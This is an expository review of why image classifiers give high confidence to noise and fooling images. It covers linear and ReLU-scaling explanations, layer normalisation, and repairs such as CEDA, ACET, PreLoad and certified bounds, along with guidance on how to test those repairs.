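Goodfellow and colleagues originally developed their linear explanation for adversarial examples, then applied it to noise. In a linear classifier with two classes, the difference between the logits is a weighted sum of the pixels, $w \cdot x$ (ignoring a constant). A change $\eta$ to the image alters that difference by $w \cdot \eta$. If no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, the best change again follows the sign of the gradient, which here is just $w$:

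$$\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(w), \qquad w \cdot \eta = \epsilon m n$$

where *n* is the number of pixels and *m* is the average size of a weight.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If every weight is 0.02 or −0.02 and every pixel changes by 0.5, each pixel shifts the logit difference by only 0.01, but 784 aligned shifts add up to 7.84. If the two classes start at 0.5 each, this raises the confidence in one of them to 0.9996. When the signs of the changes are random, most of the shifts cancel. The total is then typically about 28 × 0.01, or 0.28, which gives a confidence of 0.57 in the favoured class.

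The linear argument explains searched noise better than raw noise because a gradient search finds the right sign for every pixel, while a random draw gets about half of them wrong. Larger weights, stronger noise, or the shared response of convolutional filters would make raw noise score higher.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though nonlinear, behave linearly enough to be confident about noise. ReLU and maxout units are made of linear pieces, partly because this makes networks easier to train, and researchers tune older sigmoid networks so that their units stay mostly in the nearly straight middle of the curve. Goodfellow's team started from a handwritten 4 and moved along the sign of the gradient in both directions. The maxout network's ten logits followed nearly straight segments, and each wrong label persisted over a wide range of images. The predictions became extreme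 as the image became unrecognizable.

When a deep maxout network and softmax regression both misclassified an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A classifier with a much less linear design agreed with the maxout network only 54.3% of the time when both were wrong. The maxout network therefore seems to share much of its behaviour with a linear classifier trained on the same images.

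### Scaling an image until the network is certain

Hein and colleagues proved that multiplying all the pixel values of nearly any image by a large enough number will make a ReLU network classify it with almost total confidence. The proof covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, ordinary or leaky ReLUs, and average or max pooling.

These networks divide input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within one region, the logit of class *k* is a linear function plus a constant, $f_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$. The theorem assumes that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in any region, which is a very weak condition for a trained network. Then for almost every image *x*, there is a class *k* such that

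$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} p_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

The proof follows the straight line of images $\alpha x$ as $\alpha$ grows:

1. Each region is convex, which means that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Once the line of scaled images leaves a region, it can't return.
2. There are only finitely many regions, so the line eventually enters one that it never leaves.
3. In that last region, the logit of class *k* is $\alpha (v_k \cdot x) + a_k$. Let *k* be the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$.
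4. Its lead over any other class *j* is $\alpha (v_k - v_j) \cdot x + a_k - a_j$, which grows without limit.
5. Confidence depends only on the leads, so the confidence in class *k* approaches 1.

"Almost every" excludes images for which two classes tie for the largest $v_k \cdot x$. The next table works through a toy example in which the logits in the last region are $0.5\alpha$ for cat, $0.3\alpha + 2$ for dog and $0.1\alpha + 1$ for truck:

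| Scaling factor | Cat logit | Dog logit | Truck logit | Top confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.682 (dog) |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0.488 (cat and dog tie) |
| 30 | 15 | 11 | 4 | 0.982 (cat) |
| 60 | 30 | 20 | 7 | 0.99995 (cat) |

Confidence can fall at first, and the label can change, but the class with the steepest logit eventually takes the lead, and confidence in it rises. Dividing all the logits by a constant before the softmax, a common way to improve calibration, only delays that rise. If the constant is 100, the lead still grows without limit, but 100 times more slowly.

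To see how much scaling the networks needed in practice, Hein and colleagues took 10,000 uniform noise images, this time without blurring. For each, they found the smallest factor, starting from 1, that gave 99.9% confidence. They then clipped the scaled images back to the valid range and checked the confidence again:

| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median scaling factor | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
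| Images still above 95% confidence after clipping | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

MNIST needed the least scaling, although its network had been the least confident about blurred noise. The network's low average confidence of 0.463 may therefore depend on the blurring.

In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) tested ordinary networks on five datasets of small images and on uniform noise scaled by 10,000. For each dataset, at least 99.4% of the scaled noise exceeded the confidence threshold that 95% of real test images exceed.

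### Classifiers that lose confidence far away

The theorem describes a particular family of networks, and other classifiers can behave in the opposite way. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes its logits from the distances between the input and a set of stored examples $x_l$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl} \, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}$$

The weight $\alpha_{kl}$ determines how much example *l* counts for class *k*, and $\gamma$ determines how quickly its influence fades with distance. Far from every example, all the exponentials are close to zero, so all the logits are too. Softmax then gives each of the *K* classes a confidence of about 1/*K*.

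Hein and colleagues calculated how far away is far enough. Let *r* be the distance to the nearest stored example, and let *A* be the largest total difference between two classes' weights. Every confidence is within $\varepsilon$ of 1/*K* if

$$r^2 \geq \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\left(\frac{A}{\log(1 + K\varepsilon)}\right)$$

With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 100$, the confidence for every class is between 0.09 and 0.11 once *r* is above 2.64. Goodfellow and colleagues tested an RBF network on the same 10,000 noise samples as their MNIST networks, and its confidence was never above 50%.

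RBF networks are worse than ordinary ones at classifying images, which is why they have not replaced them. A linear unit responds to every input in a certain direction, so it generalises widely but also responds to nonsense. An RBF unit responds only near one point, and even a modest shift of the picture can move the input away from it. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper versions, but every model that responded locally enough to resist adversarial examples fitted its training data poorly. They suspect that networks are easy to fool because of the same linearity that makes them easy to train.

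### Bounded images and bounded logits

The ReLU theorem requires scaling an input without limit, so, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, it does not directly apply to images with pixel values between 0 and 1. An image whose brightest pixel is 0.1 can be scaled up by a factor of at most 10. Uniform noise almost always has some pixels close to 1, so it can hardly be scaled up at all.

The linear growth in the proof begins only after the line of scaled images enters its last linear region, which is also unlikely to happen within the valid range. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents a method that finds every point where a straight line crosses from one linear region of a network to another. In three CIFAR-10 networks, the line from a black image to a test photograph crossed about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 regions on average.

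The clipping experiment used valid images and found high confidence in nearly all of them. But clipping takes an image off the line that the theorem describes, so the theorem doesn't explain the result. Clipping also changes the picture a lot. At the median factor for CIFAR-10, it sets 88% of the values to the maximum, which leaves a mostly white image with darker specks. Networks can evidently be confident about such pictures, but the explanation has to come from how they behave at ordinary distances from the data.

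Layer normalisation creates a different limit. It takes the list of values in a layer, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\tilde z_j = \frac{z_j - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Layer normalisation turns the values 1, 2 and 6 into −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39, and it gives the same result for 1,000, 2,000 and 6,000. Multiplying its inputs by a large number therefore doesn't affect later layers. Rashid and colleagues point out that the logits stay bounded, so the confidence can't get arbitrarily close to 1 as the image is scaled up. Batch normalisation doesn't protect against this in the same way, because it rescales new inputs with statistics from the training set, so an input far from the training data can still produce enormous values.

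Transformers use layer normalisation, so the ReLU theorem doesn't cover them. Yet ViT-B/16 was the easiest to fool with static among the three ImageNet networks that Gupta and colleagues tested. Layer normalisation bounds the logits, but they can still be far apart. ViT-B/16 computes its logits from 768 normalised features. Ignoring any learned rescaling, this feature vector always has a length of $\sqrt{768}$, or about 27.7. The largest possible gap between two logits is 27.7 times the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors (plus any difference in their constants). With 1,000 classes, a gap of 16.1 gives 99.99% confidence if all the other logits are equal. The weights need to differ by only about 0.02 each to reach that gap.

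Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved a more general result about predictions far from the training data. They studied infinitely wide networks, whose average prediction after training is a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training inputs. For a broad class of networks without layer normalisation, including ReLU networks, these similarities can grow without limit as the input moves away from the training data, and for some training sets the predictions do too. A single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the average prediction bounded for every training set.

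Ziomek and colleagues found the same contrast in small real networks, with two hidden layers of 128 units, fitted to a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Outside the training range, the ordinary ReLU network's output continued in a straight line, while the outputs of the networks with layer normalisation soon levelled off.

This result offers only limited reassurance about classifiers. The theorem concerns networks that predict a number, and its bound grows in proportion to the number of training examples, so it could allow very large logits on a dataset such as ImageNet. The theorem also depends on the training process, because Ziomek and colleagues show that other weights can fit the same data equally well and still give unlimited outputs, even with layer normalisation. They also stress that a stable prediction may be wrong.

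Experiments by Kang and others seem to conflict with the noise results. Their networks with high-dimensional inputs tended to make the same prediction for inputs far from the training data, namely the constant that minimises average training error. For a classifier with equally common classes, that constant gives every class an equal probability. The 0.463 on MNIST might reflect some movement in that direction, but the 0.825 on CIFAR-10 is hard to reconcile with it. Even if classifiers generally tend towards equal probabilities, a search could still find exceptions.

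### Are networks linear enough for this explanation?

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) disputes the idea that having many pixels is enough to make small changes powerful. A larger image has more pixels to change, but it also has more pixels that contribute to its ordinary score $w \cdot x$. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the change in score and the ordinary score grow at the same rate, so their ratio stays the same.

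To test this, they enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers misread 2.7% of the digits. The change needed to make each classifier misread 99% of the digits was about 0.16 per pixel (root mean square) at both sizes, so having 51 times as many pixels did not make the classifier easier to attack.

This objection is good, but it leaves part of the linear argument intact. If we double the width and height of the MNIST image in the earlier example, each weight must shrink to a quarter of its size to give the same picture the same score. Aligned changes of 0.5 still add 7.84 to the score, but random ones now typically add only 0.14 instead of 0.28. A high dimension therefore explains why a search does so much better than random changes, but not why the aligned total is large enough to fool the classifier.

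Tanay and Griffin also constructed a problem that a linear classifier can solve with no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A trained linear classifier ignores the left half and gives equal weight to every pixel in the right half. An attacker who wants to change the label has to turn the right half from black to white, which creates a genuine member of the other class.

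Fooling images can still exist in this problem. Suppose the classifier gives a logit difference of 10 when the right half is white and −10 when it is black. If 90% of the pixels in the right half are white and the rest, scattered at random, are black, the difference is 8 and the confidence is 0.9997. Both halves of this image are noise, so it belongs to neither class as Tanay and Griffin defined them. The classifier is still confident because it measures only the average brightness of the right half.

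One proposed explanation is that a decision boundary can tilt towards the training data along directions in which the data hardly vary. A classifier can place large weights on those directions without losing accuracy on ordinary images. For fooling images, this fits well with the leftover weights at the edge of MNIST images, because noise varies freely along directions in which real images hardly vary.

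Sotoudeh and Thakur tested whether networks are linear over the distance of an adversarial change. They drew a line from each test image to a version that a one-step gradient attack had altered enough to change the label. If the linear explanation were exactly right, both ends would lie in the same linear piece, but the line crossed many pieces and tended to cross more than a line of equal length in a random direction. The gradients along the line differed from the starting gradient by more than 250% on average. They conclude that their results falsify the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

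The results rule out a constant gradient, but small changes can add up without one. The total rise in a score along a path depends only on the part of the gradient that points along the path. If the gradient changes by 2.5 times its original length, but at right angles to the path, the score rises exactly as fast as before. Part of the change probably is in such a direction, since an image space has thousands of them for any path. Sotoudeh and Thakur's average doesn't separate that part from changes along the path, so it can't show how much of the rise remains.

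Both critiques concern adversarial examples, which must fool the classifier with only a small change to an image. Searches for fooling images usually have no such limit and can recompute the gradient after every step. They need a path along which the score keeps rising, but the path can bend, so strict linearity matters most for the one-step method.

### Would a model of the images themselves help?

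The researchers who made the 2015 fooling images suspected that the problem lay in what ordinary classifiers learn. These classifiers are discriminative models, which estimate $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given an image. A generative model estimates the joint probability of images and labels, which splits into two parts:

$$p(x, y) = p(y \mid x)\, p(x)$$

The extra part, $p(x)$, describes how likely the image is, or its probability density if pixel values are continuous. A system could distrust its label whenever $p(x)$ is very low, as it might be for static. Generative models didn't scale well to ImageNet in 2015, so the researchers could not test the idea there.

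A small example shows why $p(x)$ has to be used separately. Suppose images are single numbers and two equally common classes follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, one centred at −1 and the other at 1. The correct logit difference at *x* is $2x$. At *x* = 1, the confidence in the second class is 0.88. At *x* = 10, it is above 0.99999999, although almost no examples of either class occur there. A perfect generative model gives the same confidence, because *x* = 10 is very unlikely under both classes but far less unlikely under the second. Only the density shows that the input is unusual, falling from about 0.23 at *x* = 1 to about 5 × 10<sup>−19</sup> at *x* = 10.

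Goodfellow and colleagues tested adversarial examples on one generative model, a type of deep Boltzmann machine that misread only 0.88% of MNIST digits. When they changed pixels by up to 0.25, its error rate rose to 97.5%, so being generative did not prevent these errors. But they didn't check whether the altered digits had a low $p(x)$, which the 2015 proposal depends on.

The density can also mislead. Hein and colleagues cite work by Nalisnick and others in which generative models gave high densities to images unlike anything they were meant to model. Hein and colleagues therefore considered changing how the classifier is trained more promising than adding a generative model.

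Even in a very simple model, a point can have high density and still be unlike the model's typical samples. Take 784 independent values, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The point where every value is zero has the highest density, about 10<sup>170</sup> times that of a typical sample. Yet the model almost never produces anything close to that point, because the region about 28 units away, where typical samples lie, has vastly more volume. Similarly, a model of photographs could assign a plain grey image a higher density than a photograph. A check for low density would then miss the grey image.

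A system can also compare an image with training examples without modelling all of image space. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) points out that the top confidence is a single number computed from many features. In ViT-B/16, which has 768 features, small changes to the features affect the top confidence mainly along one direction and barely affect it along the 767 perpendicular directions. The paper's method measures how far an image's features are from those of correctly classified training images with the same label, after removing the directions that vary most. Combining this distance with the confidence separated correct from incorrect predictions at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests on five ImageNet models. This shows that current classifiers compute useful information about how typical an image is, some of which is missing from the confidence score.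 The tests used altered or unusual pictures of real objects, so they don't show whether the method would catch noise.

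## Can training remove fooling images, and how would one know?

Training can make fooling images much harder for a particular search to find. Showing that they are gone is more difficult, because a network that resists the search its makers tried may still be easy to fool with another.

### An extra class for fooling images

The simplest repair is to collect fooling images, give them their own class and retrain the network. A network with *n* classes gets one more output, "fooling image", which competes with the others in the softmax. To score 99% as "starfish", an image needs a "starfish" logit at least 4.6 above its "fooling image" logit. A search therefore has to find what the target class responds to while avoiding what the new class responds to.

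Nguyen and colleagues tried training with CPPN fooling images on both of their networks. For MNIST, they evolved images against the original LeNet and trained a second network with 6,000 of them as an eleventh class, which made it about as large as each digit's class. They then evolved images against the second network, added 1,000 of those to the eleventh class and trained a third. They repeated this until they had fifteen networks.

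Retraining on fooling images did not stop evolution from producing new ones. The evolved images reached a median confidence of 99.99% on the original network and more than 97% on 12 of the 14 retrained networks. The median dropped to 72.52% on the fourth network and 76.13% on the seventh, but rose back above 97% on the next network each time. By the last round, nearly a quarter of the training images were fooling images, and the median was still 99.15%. The networks had learned to recognise earlier fooling images as a separate class, since they misclassified only about 1% of a validation set that included fooling images.

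On ImageNet, a single round of training with fooling images cut the median confidence that evolution reached from 88.1% to 11.7%. The researchers added a 1,001st class with 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class has, and trained a new network. Its error rate on the original validation photographs was 42.6%, the same as before. Overrepresenting the fooling images was necessary on ImageNet but made no difference on MNIST.

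Nguyen and colleagues suspect that a network can distinguish CPPN images from photographs more easily than from handwritten digits. To find out what the new ImageNet network had learned, they tested it on 70 recognisable CPPN images that people had bred on Picbreeder. It put 45 of them (64%) in the fooling class, although its training images had included no CPPN images like them. The network had therefore learned to recognise a style of drawing. Its training probably encouraged this, because half of the training images in the fooling class came from the first generation of evolution, before selection had raised their scores.

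The fall to 11.7% is less impressive because the researchers tested the repair with the search it was best prepared for, an evolutionary search that can only draw CPPN images and so can't easily leave the CPPN style. They did not try static or gradient ascent on the new network. The repair also introduces an error that accuracy on photographs doesn't measure, because "fooling image" is the wrong label for a picture that people recognise as a butterfly.

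### Retraining only the last layer

In 2025, Gupta and colleagues added a fooling class to three ImageNet networks, using 10,000 fooling images for training and 2,000 for validation. These are the median confidences before and after retraining:

| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, 2,000 queries per class | 90.81% → 83.97% | 51.62% → 60.05% | 79.48% → 75.42% |
| Direct, 50,000 queries per class | 99.91% → 99.72% | 79.51% → 2.60% | 99.49% → 99.95% |
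| SPOOF, 50,000 queries before and 150,000 after | 96.85% → 97.24% | 98.02% → 99.72% | 99.61% → 99.99% |

Only one of the nine results looks like a successful repair. In two others, ResNet-50 with CPPNs and ViT-B/16 with the direct encoding, the score rose even though the search had no more queries than before.

Gupta and colleagues seem to have retrained each network separately for each search, using images from that search. If so, the ResNet-50 column's 2.60% for evolved static and 99.72% for SPOOF's scattered dots belong to different networks. The table would then show how well each retrained network handles more images from the same search, but not whether a network trained on static resists dots.

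This was also a weaker repair than the one from 2015, in which Nguyen and colleagues trained every layer for about ten days, so the network could develop new features for rejecting fooling images. Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer, which computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features from the layer below, so each image's features stayed the same. In ViT-B/16, the new class consists of 768 weights and a constant. It can reject fooling images only if some weighted sum of the existing features separates them from photographs.

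The AlexNet results with CPPNs are the closest comparison between the two studies. With similar numbers of fooling images, full training in the 2015 study cut median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, while last-layer training in the 2025 study cut it from 90.81% to 83.97%. The frozen layers are the most likely reason for the difference, though the length of training also differed. The 2025 results are good evidence that retraining only the last layer of a finished network does little against fooling images, but they are not a failed replication of the 2015 result because the training method was different.

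### Training for low confidence on noise

An extra class teaches a network to name bad images. Hein and colleagues instead kept the original classes and trained the network to be unsure about noise. Their simpler method, CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), adds a term to the usual loss:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i, y_i) + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_z\left[\max_k \log p_k(z)\right]$$

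The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the training images. In the second, *z* is a random noise image, $p_k(z)$ is the confidence in class *k*, and $\lambda$ is the term's weight. With ten classes, the logarithm is 0 if the network gives one class a confidence of 1 and −2.30 if it gives each class 0.1, so training pushes the network towards equal confidence in every class on noise images. Hein and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, which meant that half of the images in every training batch were noise.

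CEDA lowers the confidence at the noise images it draws, but a search can start from one of them and climb. ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training) therefore penalises the most confident point near each noise image:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i, y_i) + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_z\left[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \max_k \log p_k(u)\right]$$

Here *u* is any image whose pixel values all lie within $\epsilon = 0.3$ of those of *z*, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly, so the method approximates it with 40 gradient steps for each noise image. For the final test, the researchers used 200 steps. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

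| | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on test photographs | 8.87% | 8.87% | 8.44% |
| Average confidence on test photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| On raw noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| On searched noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| On photographs from CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

On CIFAR-10, CEDA reduces a classifier's confidence in raw noise to the lowest possible level, but confidence still reaches 0.985 on noise found by search, so testing on raw noise alone would miss the failure. ACET lowers confidence in searched noise to 0.112 without reducing accuracy. On MNIST, CEDA alone lowered it to 0.102, slightly better than ACET's 0.162. Neither method helped with photographs of objects outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so the classifiers had learned something about noise but not how to recognize unfamiliar images in general.

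The ReLU theorem also still applies to networks trained with ACET, because ACET changes the training and not the type of network. Scaling up noise still produced 99.9% confidence on every dataset, although the median scaling factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10. It stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. More worryingly, when Hein and colleagues clipped the scaled noise back to the valid range, the SVHN network still classified 50.2% of the images with more than 95% confidence. These images are mostly white and lie far outside the boxes that ACET searched during training.

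A newer comparison suggests that the results also depend on the kind of noise. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, retested CEDA and ACET on a ResNet-18 and added a method of their own, OTIS. OTIS compresses the training images into short codes and looks for neighbouring codes that point in very different directions. It blends them and turns the blends back into images, which often look like a mixture of two classes. The network then trains to give these blends an even split. All figures are for CIFAR-10, and those for noise are average confidences:

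| | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET | OTIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on test photographs | 5.79% | 8.55% | 6.87% | 7.52% |
| Uniform noise | 87.45% | 10.04% | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| Photographs with shuffled pixels, then blurred | 85.55% | 60.51% | 64.74% | 16.18% |
| Searched noise | 98.90% | 43.04% | 10.00% | 26.42% |

ACET is perfect on two kinds of noise but poor on a third. Hein and colleagues had measured a confidence of 0.100 on shuffled, blurred noise, but they had trained on noise of that kind. The OTIS result is more interesting because OTIS never trains on noise and still lowers confidence on every kind. Tang and colleagues say it reduces overconfidence without sacrificing accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with a rise in errors from 5.79% to 7.52%. On ImageNet, OTIS raised the error rate from 23.87% to 26.43%. The tests there used only photographs and textures, so its effect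 on ImageNet fooling images is unknown.

### An extra class that wins far from the data

Since ReLU networks become certain far from the data whatever their training, some researchers have changed the network itself. Rashid and colleagues gave the extra class a logit that grows faster than all the others. If $g(x)$ is the list of features that feeds the last layer, an ordinary class has the logit $w_k \cdot g(x) + b_k$. In their method, PreLoad, the extra class has

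$$z_{\text{extra}}(x) = w \cdot g(x)^2 + b$$

where the square applies to each feature separately and every weight in *w* is positive. Suppose there is one feature, a cat's logit is $3g$ and the extra logit is $0.1g^2 - 5$. At $g = 10$, the cat wins by 30 to 5. At $g = 100$, the extra class wins by 995 to 300.

Rashid and colleagues proved that, with this change, confidence in an original class can't approach 1 as an image is scaled up without limit. For ReLU networks, they also proved that the extra class eventually gets the highest confidence for almost every image. The network still has to learn when to use the extra class near the data, so they trained it on 300,000 assorted images as well as the usual training images.

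With PreLoad, none of the noise scaled by 10,000 passed the threshold that 95% of real test images pass, on any of the five datasets. With an ordinary "none of these" class, an average of 20% passed on CIFAR-10, with an error bar of 20 points over five training runs. This is the result one would get if four runs had rejected all the noise and the fifth had accepted all of it. A plain extra class can therefore reject inputs far from the data by chance, whereas PreLoad does so reliably because it squares the features.

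However, this guarantee mostly concerns inputs far outside the range of valid pixel values, such as noise scaled by 10,000, so it offers little protection against fooling images. On a set of valid images that included noise and unfamiliar photographs, 6.0% passed the CIFAR-10 threshold with PreLoad and 5.7% with the plain extra class, so squaring brought no visible benefit. Rashid and colleagues did not test noise optimised by search. The method is also of little use in a network such as ViT-B/16, where layer normalisation already bounds the features and so prevents the extra logit from outgrowing the others.

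### Proving an upper bound

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, took a different approach and proved a limit on confidence over whole regions of image space. Their method, CCU (certified certain uncertainty), blends the network's confidence with an even split among the *M* classes:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{net}}(y \mid x)\, r(x) + \frac{1}{M}}{r(x) + 1}$$

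The ratio $r(x)$ is the density of *x* under a simple statistical model of the training images, divided by its density under another simple model of a huge assortment of other images. When $r(x)$ is large, the final confidence is almost the same as the network's own. When it is small, every class gets a confidence close to 1/*M*, whatever the network's output. With ten classes, a ratio of 1/89 keeps the final confidence at or below 0.11, even if the network's own confidence is 1.

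Each density model is a sum of 100 bell-shaped bumps, and the height of a bump at *x* depends only on the distance from *x* to its centre. That makes it possible to bound a whole ball of images at once:

1. Choose an image $x_0$ and a radius *R*.
2. If a centre is at distance *d* from $x_0$, its distance from any image in the ball is between $d - R$ and $d + R$.
3. Use the smallest possible distances for the training-image model and the largest possible ones for the other model. This gives the largest value that *r* could take in the ball.
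4. Put that value into the formula and assume that the network is certain.

In a toy case with one bump of each kind and equal peak heights, let the training-image bump have width 1 and be 10 away from $x_0$, and let the other bump have width 2 and be 2 away. With ten classes, the bounds are:

| Radius of the ball | Largest possible *r* | Upper bound on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0017 | 0.102 |
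| 6 | 1 | 0.550 |
| 7 | 277 | 0.997 |

The bound is strong up to a certain radius and quickly becomes useless beyond it. Within that radius, it applies to every image, including those no search has visited.

For each of five datasets, Meinke and Hein took 200 images of uniform noise and calculated the largest ball around each in which the confidence could not exceed 1.1 times an even split (11% for ten classes). They then ran a gradient search with 500 steps and 50 random restarts inside the same balls. Against ordinary networks, the search found an image with higher confidence than the median test image every time.

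The method raised the error rate from 5.6% to 5.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.3% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100. It also needs a large collection of assorted images, and the one Meinke and Hein used, 80 Million Tiny Images, is no longer available. The trained network also gives low confidence to some real photographs. On CIFAR-10, 5.3% of the test images scored below 11%, so a system that rejected everything under the proven limit would reject those too.

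The bound covers balls around noise but not images elsewhere. In the 2026 retest by Tang and colleagues, CCU scored 10.00% on both uniform and searched noise but 74.95% on shuffled, blurred photographs, which the proof does not cover.

Later methods bound the network's own confidence instead of blending in a second model. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, used interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper limits on every unit's value, layer by layer. If two pixels *x* and *y* can each be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, a unit that computes $x + y$ must lie between 0.8 and 1.2. The limits at the last layer give an upper bound on confidence for every image whose pixels stay within the given ranges, and training then lowers that bound.

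Such bounds are safe but often loose. If two units both compute $x + y$, their difference is always 0, but intervals alone only place it between −0.4 and 0.4, because they don't record that the two units vary together. This looseness grows from layer to layer. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein still obtained useful bounds with little loss in accuracy, and the bounds held for kinds of unfamiliar image they had not used in training. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines bounds of this general type with high accuracy and good detection of ordinary unfamiliar photographs.

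The boxes are a serious limitation for fooling images. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) reports that certified methods can't yet compete with adversarially trained ones when each pixel value may change by up to 8/255, the usual limit in this research and only about 3% of the brightness range. A search for a fooling image has no such limit, and a box of that size around a black canvas would exclude nearly everything that SPOOF draws.

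### How to test a repair

A claim that training has fixed the problem needs to include the network's accuracy and confidence on real photographs, because a network that gives every class the same confidence for every image can't be fooled but is useless. The tests should also include recognisable pictures in an unusual style, such as Picbreeder images, because the ImageNet network retrained in 2015 rejected most of those while keeping its accuracy on photographs.

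The test should use a search that played no part in the training. Meinke and Hein trained a version of ACET on uniform noise, with the usual box of 0.3 around each image, and then attacked it inside CCU's balls. The balls use a distance that treats changes common among real images as small, so their shape differs from that of the boxes and the two overlap little. The attack found noise that scored above the median real image in 64.5% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 96.5% on CIFAR-100. Both kinds of region surround the same type of noise, so changing the shape was enough to make the training fail. When they trained ACET around assorted small photographs instead, the same attack succeeded in 0% and 3.5% of cases.

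Gradient searches and gradient-free searches fail for different reasons, so a repair should be tested against both. ACET trains a network to assign almost exactly 0.1 confidence to everything near a noise image. Gradient ascent may stall on such a plateau even if a high-confidence image lies a little further out, where larger random changes might reach it. Gradient-free searches get stuck too, as differential evolution did on blue backgrounds where a white-box method succeeded. The two studies that retrained networks with a fooling class used only gradient-free searches, and the attacks on ACET and CCU followed gradients, so none of these repairs has been tested against both.

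A test should increase the attack's query budget until the scores level off. Gupta and colleagues did this for SPOOF, whose scores on the retrained networks were still climbing at 50,000 queries. Retraining that only triples the number of queries an attack needs may still be useful, but it doesn't prevent the attack. Measuring the delay requires running the attack on the original network with the same larger budget, but Gupta and colleagues ran SPOOF on it for only 50,000 queries.

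Results for every class matter because a median can hide high scores in some classes. The 2025 study's best result was a median of 2.60% on ResNet-50, but the mean was 16.06%, so the upper half of the classes must have averaged about 30%. Evolutionary search still made the target the top label for 35.4% of the classes. An attacker who needs only one fooling image will pick the easiest class, so the highest scores matter more than the median.

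Even a test that follows all these rules can't prove that a network has no fooling images. A search evaluates a limited number of images, and the best score it finds is only a lower limit on the highest score that exists. A proven bound is an upper limit, so the two enclose the answer:

$$\text{best score found} \;\le\; \text{highest score in the region} \;\le\; \text{proven bound}$$

For CCU on CIFAR-10, the search result is close to the proven limit. The search found no confidence above 10.01% in any of the 200 balls, and the proof rules out anything above 11%. ACET has no proven limit, so a low score from a search could mean that confident images are absent or just hard to find.

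The lack of a useful bound doesn't prove that a repair has failed. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) considers a guarantee for models that answer questions about images. If no attack can move any confidence score by more than $\gamma$, a right answer that starts more than $2\gamma$ above a wrong one must stay above it, because an attack can at most lower the right answer's score by $\gamma$ and raise the wrong answer's by $\gamma$. None of the methods the paper tests for reading out confidence meets this standard. Yet one of them still ranks right answers above wrong ones more often than chance under attack, although some individual scores move further than the guarantee allows.
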